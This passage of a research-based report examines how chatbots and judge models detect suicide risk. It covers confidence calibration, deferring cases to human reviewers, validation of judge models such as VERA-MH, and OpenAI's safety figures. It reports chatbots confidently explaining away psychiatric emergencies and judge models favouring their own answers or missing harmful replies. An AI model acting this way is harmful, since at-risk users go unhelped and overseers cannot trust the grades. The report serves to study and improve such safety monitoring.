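|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 36% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 14% | 13% |

A nurse who trusted only the high-confidence answers would have avoided hardly any errors. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* also found almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy in models' answers to patients' questions about radiology. Overall, 88.4% of the worst errors came with high confidence, ranging from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

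In the psychiatric cases, 95.6% of the chatbots' 1,665 confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. If a service had sent only the cases with lower ratings to a human reviewer, the reviewer would have received about 73 cases and none of the missed emergencies. Based on the published totals, at least 44% of the high-confidence answers gave the wrong urgency level, usually one that was too high.

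Most of these models are now old, and newer ones show signs of improvement. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence still exceeded accuracy on average across varied tasks, but that reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested models on simulated conversations based on emergency department records. Most were at least as confident when they severely underestimated a patient's urgency as when they were right, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on average when they made these errors. That average doesn't show how many dangerous errors still came with high confidence, and the test covered emergency medicine in general, not specifically distressed or confused users.

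### Whether token probabilities or repeated answers work better

A model's token probabilities can be a better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures in nine models on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.70, and token probability did so with an AUC of 0.87.

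The researchers then chose the threshold for each measure that best separated right from wrong answers. Of GPT-4o's roughly 280 wrong answers, about 72 (26%) were above the threshold for stated confidence and about 36 (13%) were above the threshold for token probability. Because they chose the thresholds using the same questions, both measures would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

Token probabilities are an improvement for multiple-choice questions, but they are harder to use in a chatbot. Some developers don't provide them, so the researchers had to leave out Claude and Gemini. In an ordinary reply, the model's judgement of the user may also be spread over several sentences, so no single token represents it.

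Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures its consistency, which can be high even when its answers are wrong. In *Between Help and Harm*, three models each labelled the same messages by type of crisis three times. Each model's labels were consistent across the three rounds (0.86 to 0.94 on a version of kappa), but the models' average agreement with experts was only 0.58 to 0.65. The experts agreed with each other even less (about 0.55), so some of that gap reflects ambiguous messages. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, one model gave identical ratings of crisis transcripts every time under one set of instructions. Its settings made its output as predictable as possible, so the identical ratings are weak evidence that it was correct. Elbarbary and colleagues report that its ratings of critical clinical items had poor validity under every set-up.

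*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* likewise found that confidence based on repeated answers was too high, even for the best models it tested. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In tests with factual questions, small changes did not clearly disturb confident errors more than confident correct answers. A model that mistakes a hint of suicide for tiredness may make the same error each time it is asked.

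Combining signals may help determine when a model should decline to answer. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, was unreliable for this purpose in some models. Adding a second signal, designed to predict whether an answer was correct, generally improved results on general and medical questions.

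### Passing uncertain cases to a person

In deferral, software decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) cites work on the idea from as early as 1970. According to *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a confidence signal is valuable in such a system if withholding the doubtful answers reduces errors among the rest.

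A model can also defer cases to another model. In *ConfTriage* (2026), a language model assessing whether lung nodules were cancerous decided 76.5% of cases itself and passed the rest to a specialist model. According to the paper, any clinical use must also include an audit of the language model's stated confidence and a way to refer cases to a human reader.

Referring uncertain cases to a human reviewer can't correct the model's error when it confidently classifies an at-risk user as safe, because nobody else sees that case. Suppose a chatbot sorts 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of which involve a user at risk.

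| Chatbot's judgement | At risk | Not at risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the user is at risk | 800 | 500 | The chatbot offers crisis resources |
| Unsure | 120 | 4,500 | A person reviews the conversation |
| Confident that the user is safe | 80 | 94,000 | Nothing |

Reviewers read 4,620 conversations. Even if they make no mistakes, the system misses 80 of the 1,000 at-risk users, because reviewers don't see the conversations that the model confidently labels "safe". Evaluators could estimate the number missed only by sampling those conversations as well.

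Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error "false reassurance" in *CURA*. They measure the share of truly high-risk patients to whom a model assigns both low risk and low uncertainty, each below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equivalent figure in the example above is 8%.

Their measure shows again why calibration isn't enough. In one of their datasets, 0.88% of patients died within a week of leaving hospital. A model that gave every patient a 0.88% risk would be perfectly calibrated on average, yet by their definition it would falsely reassure every patient who died. Wang and colleagues developed a training method that penalises confident errors and takes account of what happened to similar patients. It gave the lowest false reassurance rate in four of five prediction tasks. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies that build on another developer's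 chatbot usually lack. The researchers also tested it only on past records from one hospital.

A model can also have a low false reassurance rate just because it is more cautious. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists in predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The model wrongly rated fewer of the patients who developed the complication as low risk, but it also rated fewer of the other patients as low risk. Its advantage came from a more cautious threshold, not from a better ability to tell the two groups apart.

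In a conversation, the software also has to decide when to act. *DoC* (2026) notes that many existing methods decide only once whether to answer or abstain, based on fixed information. A chatbot that is unsure whether a user is suicidal can ask another question before it involves a human reviewer. The answer may resolve the uncertainty, but each extra turn delays help if the user is in immediate danger.

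### When two checks share a blind spot

The model talking with the user has advantages as a safety check. It can read the whole conversation, including its own replies, ask for missing facts, and respond to a danger immediately. The check adds little computation because the model has to process the message anyway. In the emergency department simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a simple statistical model predicted a patient's urgency more accurately as it received more facts from the conversation. After ten rounds of questions, its accuracy was 59%, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common urgency level.

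The best evidence from real use comes from the Ash audit, in which the model talking with users offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 at-risk conversations that the separate classifier missed.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same users as the first:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each check misses 10% of 1,000 at-risk users.

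| Overlap between the checks | Users missed by both | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The errors are independent | 10 | 1% |
| The second check misses half of what the first misses | 50 | 5% |
| Both checks miss the same users | 100 | 10% |

In the middle row, the second check misses 50 of the 100 users the first missed and 50 of the 900 it caught, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. Testing each check separately would therefore give the same results in all three rows, even though five times as many users get no help in the middle row as in the top one.

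Automated checks are likely to miss some of the same cases because most software has trouble recognising indirect messages. This risk is greatest when a model checks its own judgement, since the same misreading can affect both its verdict and its stated confidence. In the psychiatric emergencies they missed, chatbots often explained the danger away and then reported high confidence.

The two checks in Ash have less in common because they run separately. The conversing model failed to offer resources in only 3.75% of the conversations that the classifier missed, far below the 50% in the middle row. This doesn't show that their errors are independent, because the figure covers only conversations that the judge model flagged, and the audit doesn't report how often the conversing model failed in conversations that the classifier caught. The errors would look independent if that rate were also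 about 4%, but if it were 1%, the model would be nearly four times as likely to fail when the classifier had failed too.

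## Using a second model to grade conversations

In the Ash audit, a judge model graded 20,000 conversations so that psychologists had to read only 344. Judge models are also cheap. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) estimate in *VERA-MH* that evaluating one chatbot with their open-source test of responses to suicide risk costs about $220. Whether a company can rely on a judge model's grades depends on how closely they match clinicians' grades, and on which conversations the model and clinicians grade differently.

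### From transcript to grade

The judge receives a transcript and a rubric (a written set of criteria) and returns a grade. In the simplest design, both go into a single prompt. Belli and colleagues tried this first and found the reasons for the grades "opaque". They didn't have the judge generate explanations, because these might not reflect how it had reached its grades.

Their current judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, one at a time. The questions cover whether the chatbot did something harmful or left out something important, starting with the most serious faults. Suppose a woman types that she can't see the point of waking up tomorrow, and the chatbot suggests a better bedtime routine. The judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the chatbot failed to check for suicidal thoughts. That settles the grade for this part of the rubric, and the judge moves on to the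 next part. A chatbot gets the top grade only if the judge finds none of the listed faults. Developers can see which fault lowered the grade, but not any lesser faults in the same part.

A judge model may grade the same conversation differently each time, so evaluators often run it several times and use the most common grade. They can also do this with grades from several models, called a "jury". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) applies both methods to replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Repeated runs correct random errors, but not an error that the judge makes every time.

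Companies use judges for three purposes, and a missed case matters differently in each.

| Use | What the judge reads | Effect of missing a harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Usually conversations with simulated users | The chatbot's score is too high |
| Auditing | Past conversations with real users | The count of failures is too low |
| Live alerts | Conversations as they happen | A user may get no help |

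A judge may be good enough for testing but not for live alerts. If it misses the same share of harmful replies from two versions of a chatbot, it can still show which version is better, but in live use those misses would leave some users' crises undetected. People may also make the final decision in live use. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company sends conversations about planned violence against others to a small trained team, which can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police.

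### The VERA-MH validation

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared VERA-MH's judge with clinicians at Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. Three language models played ten invented adults in 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The adults differed in suicide risk, from none to immediate, and in how openly they talked about it. Each conversation had at most 20 turns or 4,000 words.

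Six licensed clinicians graded the conversations without knowing which chatbot was involved, and three clinicians graded each conversation. They assessed whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. On each of these five dimensions, they could grade the chatbot's behaviour as "best practice", "suboptimal" but unlikely to do harm, or "high potential for harm", or mark the dimension as not relevant. This produced 450 items with three grades each, and the grade that at least two clinicians chose became the consensus. Four judge models then graded the same conversations with the same rubric.

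| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| Judge with the clinicians' consensus | 0.77 to 0.82, depending on the model |
| The four judge models with each other | 0.78 |
| One judge model with itself over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the model |

The best judge's 0.82 came from comparing it with the majority view of three clinicians, which is steadier and so easier to match than one clinician's opinion. That score therefore doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than a clinician. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as an additional rater alongside the individual clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. That is still a good result, because the judge differed from the clinicians about as much as they differed from each other.

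The last two rows suggest that a jury of different models could correct more errors than repeated runs of one model, which gave nearly the same grades each time. Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling grades from several judges.

The clinicians were unanimous on 75% of the items. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. This is partly because the rubric bases the grade on the most serious fault, so a single missing question can move a reply from the top to the bottom. Agreement might be lower elsewhere, since all six clinicians worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback between rounds. The study's authors also work for Spring Health and own shares in it.

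### High agreement and missed harm

The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" for 106 of the 450 items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 82 of these (77%) and GPT-5.2 identified 90 (85%), with the other two judges within that range, so each judge missed between 16 and 24. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement with the clinicians (alpha 0.82), while GPT-5.2 had one of the lowest (0.78). A developer who chose the judge with the highest alpha would therefore have picked the one that missed the most high-harm items, although the difference of eight items could be due to chance.

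Alpha can hide such misses because the form used here counts every disagreement equally. A hypothetical judge could grade half of the 106 harmful items as "suboptimal", match the consensus on the other 344, and still have an alpha of 0.83 if the grades were distributed roughly as the clinicians' were. That is higher than the alpha of any of the four real judges.

A percentage of all comparisons can mislead in the same way. GPT-4o gave a "best practice" or "suboptimal" grade where a clinician saw high potential for harm in 61 of 1,350 comparisons, or 4.5%. But clinicians gave the harmful grade only 322 times, so GPT-4o understated the harm in at least 19% of those cases. It understated harm slightly more often than it overstated it (61 times against 53), although Bentley and colleagues suggest that it tends to err on the side of caution. They note that its most common disagreement was to see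 high potential for harm where a clinician saw best practice.

These are failures to flag harmful replies, not failures to detect at-risk users. Of the 322 harmful grades clinicians gave, 145 were for chatbots not properly asking about suicidal thoughts, 134 were for giving inadequate or no guidance to human care, and only four were for overlooking the risk altogether.

GPT-4o's grades were close to the clinicians' on whether chatbots asked about suicidal thoughts, but not on whether they respected the limits of an AI. On that second question, GPT-4o graded 3% of conversations as harmful, compared with 14% of the clinicians' ratings. Most of the difference came from chatbots that diagnosed the user with a specific condition, a problem marked in 27 of the clinicians' 270 ratings but only one of GPT-4o's 90. An overall score would not show this weakness. Clearer instructions might fix it.

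### Ten simulated users

All ten simulated users were adults, and they can't represent the many ways that real people express distress. The clinicians rated the simulated users' overall presentation as mostly realistic (a median of 4 out of 5) but gave their way of communicating a median of only 3. The most common complaint was that the simulated users repeated themselves. Belli and colleagues advise caution even with these ratings, because clinicians are used to therapy sessions and people tend to be more direct with chatbots.

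The simulated users also didn't always behave as intended. Clinicians rated how openly the simulated users disclosed their thoughts, and these ratings matched the researchers' instructions only 37% of the time. This is a serious problem for a test of hidden risk, because a model told to be guarded may reveal more than a guarded person would. The judge and clinicians also appeared to agree less when disclosure or suicide risk was lower, though these groups were small. The results may therefore be worse for users who only hint at their distress.

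The current version of VERA-MH has 100 simulated users, 10 of whom have no suicide risk. The simulated users still write only in English and mostly reflect life in the United States. Each conversation is separate, so the test can't show whether a chatbot would connect a remark made today with one from last week. It also grades only the chatbot's text, not any crisis banner.

Simulated conversations also can't establish how many false alarms a judge would raise in ordinary use. Nearly a quarter of the clinicians' grades in the validation were "high potential for harm". In a random sample of real conversations, most of which have nothing to do with suicide, even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than there are real failures. The Ash audit tested a judge on real conversations, but its random sample included only six in which the user was at risk.

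### OpenAI's automated and clinical grades

In October 2025, OpenAI published automated and clinician ratings of an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the automated grader rated 91% of the new version's replies as compliant with the company's rules, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new version than from the older GPT-4o (n = 630).

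Both results are encouraging, but they can't be compared directly. The 91% is a share of all replies, while the 52% is a reduction from a starting point that OpenAI didn't give. If clinicians had objected to 40% of GPT-4o's answers, they would still object to about 19% of the new model's, but if they had objected to 10%, the new figure would be about 5%. The two results also used different comparison models. Even when the automated scores are converted into reductions in failures, the two methods give different results.

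| Topic | Automated compliance, August to October GPT-5 | Implied fall in failures | Clinicians' reduction from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |

The gap is largest for the last two topics. This may be because the August version of GPT-5 did worse on them than GPT-4o, which left more room for improvement. Another possible reason is that OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to train its models and to track their performance. A model trained to follow a set of rules may improve more when it is graded against those rules than when clinicians judge it. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but OpenAI could do so by reporting how often its automated grader and its clinicians agreed about the same replies.

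Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, so what counts as "undesired" depends partly on who is grading. The automated result also depends on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports scores of 87.4% and 93.3% for the same two versions of GPT-5 on a test of conversations about self-harm intent. Failures fell by 47% on this test, compared with 61% on the other. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so none of the figures is the failure rate in ordinary use.

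Newer models show similar results, but the evidence about distress is more limited. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier models on internal tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including some where the danger emerges only from the context. That ability should help with indirect signs of suicide risk, but the finding covers many kinds of harmful request, not just suicide and self-harm.

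### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

The October 2025 report also includes the estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, along with similar estimates for other kinds of distress.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (messages: any suicidal ideation or intent, explicit or implied) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
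| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such low figures. If the software's error rates are known, the true share follows from the share it flags:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

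Suppose the software flags 0.15% of users. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the true share would be 0.06%, because most flags would be false alarms. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.99%, it would be 0.28%. The report doesn't give the software's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether OpenAI corrected for its errors, so 0.15% is best treated as a rough estimate.

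### Smaller tests of other judges

Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, describes ASTRA, a monitor intended to work independently of the chatbot it checks. ASTRA uses GPT-5-Chat to look for eight kinds of problem, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's. Three clinicians wrote 100 test conversations, in which about half the problems were subtle and half were obvious. Two raters labelled the conversations using the same instructions as ASTRA, and a third settled disagreements.

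ASTRA found every conversation in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms. It was less successful at judging the chatbot's replies. The published figures imply that it missed 6 of 23 conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts (a sensitivity of 74%). In 7 of the 100 conversations, it missed at least one problem involving self-harm or harm to others.

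The perfect score for users' self-harm is based on only 21 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 84%. The interval for specificity extends down to 95%, and that uncertainty matters even more for live alerts. If 0.15% of users were at risk, only about 3% of alerts would be correct at a specificity of 95%, compared with about 60% at 99.9%. The test is too small to tell these two specificities apart. Szoke says the results don't show that ASTRA is ready for real use, and suggests running it several times and taking a majority vote.

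In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) used judges for red-teaming, or deliberately searching a system for dangerous failures. They simulated 369 therapy sessions for alcohol problems. One judge looked for crises in the patient's messages. When it found a crisis, a second judge checked whether the chatbot had assessed the danger, calmed the patient, recommended emergency services and asked for human help.

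The crisis detector correctly labelled 37 of 40 Reddit posts (93%) in a test with ten posts for each of three kinds of crisis and ten without a crisis. The three posts it got wrong all showed severe psychological decompensation, such as a loss of contact with reality, and it labelled them "no crisis".

In the table by Steenstra and colleagues, the detector missed three of the 30 crises and raised no false alarms on the ten harmless posts. They nevertheless interpret the results as a slight tendency towards false alarms, which they consider desirable. They probably misread the "no crisis" label's precision, which was only 77% because some crises received that label. In the simulations, a missed crisis would also escape the second judge, so nobody would learn how the chatbot had handled it.

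A model used as a judge can also give consistent verdicts that are wrong. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to check whether chatbots' replies followed four safety rules. Its verdicts were identical in three runs. Yet of 65 replies that contained a US emergency or crisis number, it marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the reply contained such a resource, its answer was yes for 54 of the 55.

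The model could evidently recognise the number but did not use that fact when applying the rule. Lyu and colleagues therefore built an alternative in which the model extracts facts, a text search finds the numbers and fixed rules decide the outcome. This removed the error, but the alternative wrongly faulted 39 of the 81 replies that needed no correction under the crisis-resource rule, compared with 23 for the judge. Both missed 2 of the 13 real violations.

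### When one model family writes, answers and grades

Evaluators may use closely related models for every part of a test. Belli and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 to help write VERA-MH's simulated users, which clinicians then checked. Their cost estimate assumes that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 play the users and that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the conversations. If the chatbot under test is also a GPT model, OpenAI's models help write the simulated users, play them, reply to them and grade the replies.

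The simulated user, the chatbot and the judge can all rely on the same patterns of how distress is expressed. A simulated user may hint at suicide in phrases that related models easily recognise but that a real person would not use. The conversation then seems subtle to the evaluators but is easy for the chatbot, and the judge is unlikely to flag the problem. Using models from different companies reduces this risk but may not remove it, since they were trained on much of the same text.

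A judge may also favour its own answers, a tendency called self-preference or self-enhancement bias. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbots 85% of the time, but favoured its own answers and longer ones, and was affected by the order of the answers. The paper also cites a later study that found no bias towards longer answers, so such biases may depend on the judge and the task.

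In the VERA-MH validation, GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians was highest when it graded conversations with GPT-4o (an alpha of 0.92) and lowest when it graded those with Gemini 3 (0.71). Bentley and colleagues checked for same-model bias and found a similar pattern with the other judges, which suggests that GPT-4o's conversations were easier to grade. High agreement is also weak evidence of bias, because a judge that scored its own conversations too high would disagree with the clinicians more.

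A better test compares how harshly the judge and the clinicians grade the same replies, because the judge's grades alone can't show whether it favors its own. Suppose a judge finds harm in 10% of its own replies and 20% of another model's. If clinicians find the same rates, the judge is fair and its own replies are safer. If clinicians find harm in 20% of both, the judge has been too lenient on its own replies.

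### When the judge or the chatbot changes

A validation result applies only to the judge, instructions and kind of chatbot tested. Belli and colleagues warn that companies can change closed models without notice, and that the software around a model may change even when its version number stays the same. A chatbot's score could then rise because the judge has become more lenient.

Rewording the instructions can have a similar effect. When Lyu and colleagues revised their rules and their fact-finding prompt, the share of replies their system blocked rose from 6% to 16%, even though the 500 conversations, the chatbot's replies and the underlying model were the same. Nearly all of the increase came from the reworded prompt, since applying the new rules to the facts found with the old prompt changed only one outcome.

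Clinicians in the VERA-MH study were less consistent in practice rounds when chatbots gave longer, more complex answers. A judge validated on short replies may therefore do worse on a newer chatbot's long ones, even if the judge itself hasn't changed. Bentley and colleagues have also changed VERA-MH since the validation, partly to make the simulated users less repetitive, and say that new versions need their own validation.

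Developers can detect changes in a judge by having it regrade a fixed set of conversations that clinicians have already graded. To detect whether changes in the chatbot have affected the judge's accuracy, they also need clinicians to grade some of the chatbot's recent conversations. If a judge's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, developers comparing two separate samples would need about 290 harmful replies in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

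### Whether a validated judge can replace clinicians

Replacing human graders is easiest to justify for a narrow task, such as applying the VERA-MH rubric to another batch of similar conversations. On that task, the judge model agrees with clinicians about as closely as they agree with each other, grades more consistently from one run to the next and costs far less. Paying three clinicians to read every test conversation would add little for finding out whether an update has made a chatbot much better or worse.

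Even a comparison between chatbots can go wrong if the judge detects one chatbot's faults more reliably than the other's. Suppose 15% of chatbot A's replies are harmful and the judge detects 90% of them, while 20% of chatbot B's are harmful and the judge detects 60%. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rates would be 13.5% for A and 12% for B, so B would appear safer even though more of its replies are harmful. Agreement differed between GPT-4o's and Gemini 3's conversations, which is a reason to check for this problem before publishing a ranking.

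The evidence doesn't support replacing clinicians in audits or live alerts. In simulated conversations, the VERA-MH judges used a rubric that clinicians had written and still missed 15–23% of the replies that clinicians considered most harmful. In a study by Li and colleagues, cited by Lyu and colleagues, judges overrated the quality of mental health advice and missed many safety concerns that professionals had identified. A judge can apply a rubric to thousands of conversations, but it may miss a new kind of harm that the rubric doesn't mention. Bentley and colleagues themselves say that VERA-MH should not replace human oversight or serve as a comprehensive safety certificate.

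## What human reviewers add and what they miss

Evaluators test judge models against clinicians' grades, and some companies have people check serious flags before acting on them. But people also overlook crises, disagree with each other and run out of time.

### Four jobs for people

"Human review" can mean any of four jobs.

| Job | When people do it | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Label test data | Before release | Makes a wrong answer count as right |
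| Check flagged cases | Before the system acts | Lets a false alarm through or dismisses a real crisis |
| Audit unflagged cases | Usually afterwards | Leaves missed users uncounted |
| Contact the person | After a confirmed flag | Gives unsuitable help, or none |

A company can truthfully say that people review its flags even if nobody ever reads an unflagged conversation.

Mistakes in labelling carry over into any later work that relies on the labels. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), which compares language models on calls to one helpline, warns that a model can at best reproduce the operators' judgement, including their errors.

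People who check flags can remove false alarms, but they can't recover a miss, and they may add misses of their own:

sensitivity after review = classifier's sensitivity × share of flagged at-risk users whom reviewers confirm

In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, the classifier flagged 900 of 1,000 at-risk users and 1,980 others. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the 900 and dismiss 90% of the 1,980. The service then acts on 855 real cases and 198 false alarms, so the share of correct alerts rises from 31% to 81%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5%.

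### Predicting an attempt and recognising a disclosure

Clinicians are poor at predicting who will harm themselves. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, 2019) combined eight evaluations in which clinicians had sorted patients into high and low risk without a formal scale. Most of the patients had come to a hospital after self-harm, and the others were psychiatric inpatients. The clinicians correctly identified 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves (sensitivity) and 85% of those who did not (specificity). Only 22% of the patients they rated as high risk harmed themselves during follow-up periods of one month to two years.

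About 14% of predictions concerned a patient who later self-harmed. At that rate, picking the same number of high-risk patients at random would have caught roughly 17% of the later cases, so clinicians' judgement helped a little. The 31% sensitivity estimate is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 18% to 50%), partly because clinicians used different thresholds for high risk. Adding up all 22,499 predictions instead gives a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 69%, largely because one big evaluation counted medium-risk patients as high risk.

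Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, describe clinicians' predictions of suicide as only slightly better than chance. Another study, cited in *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*, found that clinicians predicted suicide attempts moderately well (AUC 0.73) but deaths no better than chance (AUC 0.55). The confidence interval for deaths ran from 0.36 to 0.73, so the study could not rule out moderate skill there too. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), which pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research, found that known risk factors also predicted only slightly better than chance.

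The main obstacle is that suicide is rare, especially over short periods. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, using a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%.

| Period | False alarms per correct prediction of suicide |
|---|---|
| One year | about 77 |
| One month | about 220 |
| One week | about 660 |
| One day | about 4,600 |

A person reviewing a chatbot's flags can decide how to respond without forecasting what the user will do. This matters because the reviewer has to decide within the hour, and forecasts are least reliable over so short a period. If a woman types that she can't see the point of waking up tomorrow, the reviewer can work out whether she is expressing a wish to be dead and what help she needs now, either from the conversation or by having somebody ask her. Teismann and colleagues compare this approach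 to that of doctors, who investigate chest pain because the threat is plausible and serious.

Recognising suicidal thoughts and predicting suicide also have different right answers. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,000 referrals to psychiatric services. Suicidal thoughts were present in 76.4% of emergency cases but were very weakly associated with later suicide. A reviewer can therefore correctly recognise suicidal thoughts in a user who never attempts suicide.

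People seem much better at recognising users at risk, at least when the signs are in the text. In the Ash audit, two psychologists agreed on 332 (97%) of the 343 conversations for which Stamatis and colleagues report agreement figures. Since about a quarter of the conversations involved a user at risk, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.9. But the judge model had selected these conversations, so they may have been clearer than average. Reviewers also can't recognise risk that doesn't show in the text, and Teismann and colleagues report that about 50–60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't disclose them.

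### Clinicians and language models on the same cases

*Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee et al., 2024) is an early direct comparison from Brightside, a US telehealth company. The researchers gave GPT-4 and six senior clinicians the short texts in which patients had described their problems on joining, and asked them to predict whether each patient would report suicidal thoughts with a plan. Of the patients, 140 had reported a plan when they joined, 120 did so later, and 200 never reported suicidal thoughts. The researchers then also told GPT-4 and the clinicians whether each patient had attempted suicide before.

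| What they had to identify | Information | Clinicians: sensitivity, precision | GPT-4: sensitivity, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan on joining | Patient's text | 53%, 70% | 62%, 60% |
| A plan on joining | Text and past attempts | 59%, 77% | 59%, 54% |
| A plan later on | Patient's text | 40%, 59% | 46%, 48% |
| A plan later on | Text and past attempts | 46%, 69% | 74%, 48% |

GPT-4 reached the 74% in the last row by flagging far more people than the clinicians did. The published rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 96 of the 200 patients without suicidal thoughts, compared with about 25 for the average clinician. Much of the difference therefore comes from GPT-4's lower threshold for flagging a patient. The clinicians also had to work from a few lines of text without asking the patient anything, which is not how they normally assess risk.

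More recent comparisons use harder or more varied tasks, though still with models that are now old. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, asked five behavioural health experts to rate 125 invented journal entries as no, low, moderate or high risk. The experts' exact agreement was 56%. On the 42 entries they felt least confident about, their kappa was 0.12, meaning agreement was barely better than chance. In 92% of cases, a group of five GPT models matched the experts' consensus on whether to intervene, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%.

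That result shows that the models could reproduce a panel's decision, but not whether they were better or worse than the experts, because the experts' consensus was the reference standard. One of the five models had also written the entries, so the test may have favored the models.

Real crisis chats were harder to assess. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, four experts from a German crisis service for young people agreed closely on which chats were low risk (alpha 0.91) but less closely on which were high risk (0.63). Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, identified at most 62% of the high-risk chats and 31% of the very-high-risk ones. With the simplest instructions, it identified about 5% of each. Some of these errors were probably small, because a very-high-risk chat rated "high" counted as missed.

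Researchers have also compared models with people at judging replies to a suicidal person. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire that asks how suitable various replies are. Scores measure distance from the ratings of expert suicidologists, so lower is better. According to a later review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals had in earlier research. GPT-4o scored 45.7, about the same as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about the same as untrained school staff. All three models tended to rate replies as more suitable than the experts did.

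Human reviewers can also differ in how strict they are. When two experts rated the same chatbot replies for *Between Help and Harm*, one gave the higher rating in 33.2% of cases and the other in 6.8%. If people reviewing live flags differ as much, the reviewer on duty could determine whether a user's relative gets a message.

### Alerts that people ignore or trust too much

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many false alarms that they stop responding to real ones. Automation bias, by contrast, occurs when people rely too heavily on the software, accepting a wrong alert or treating the lack of an alert as proof that all is well.

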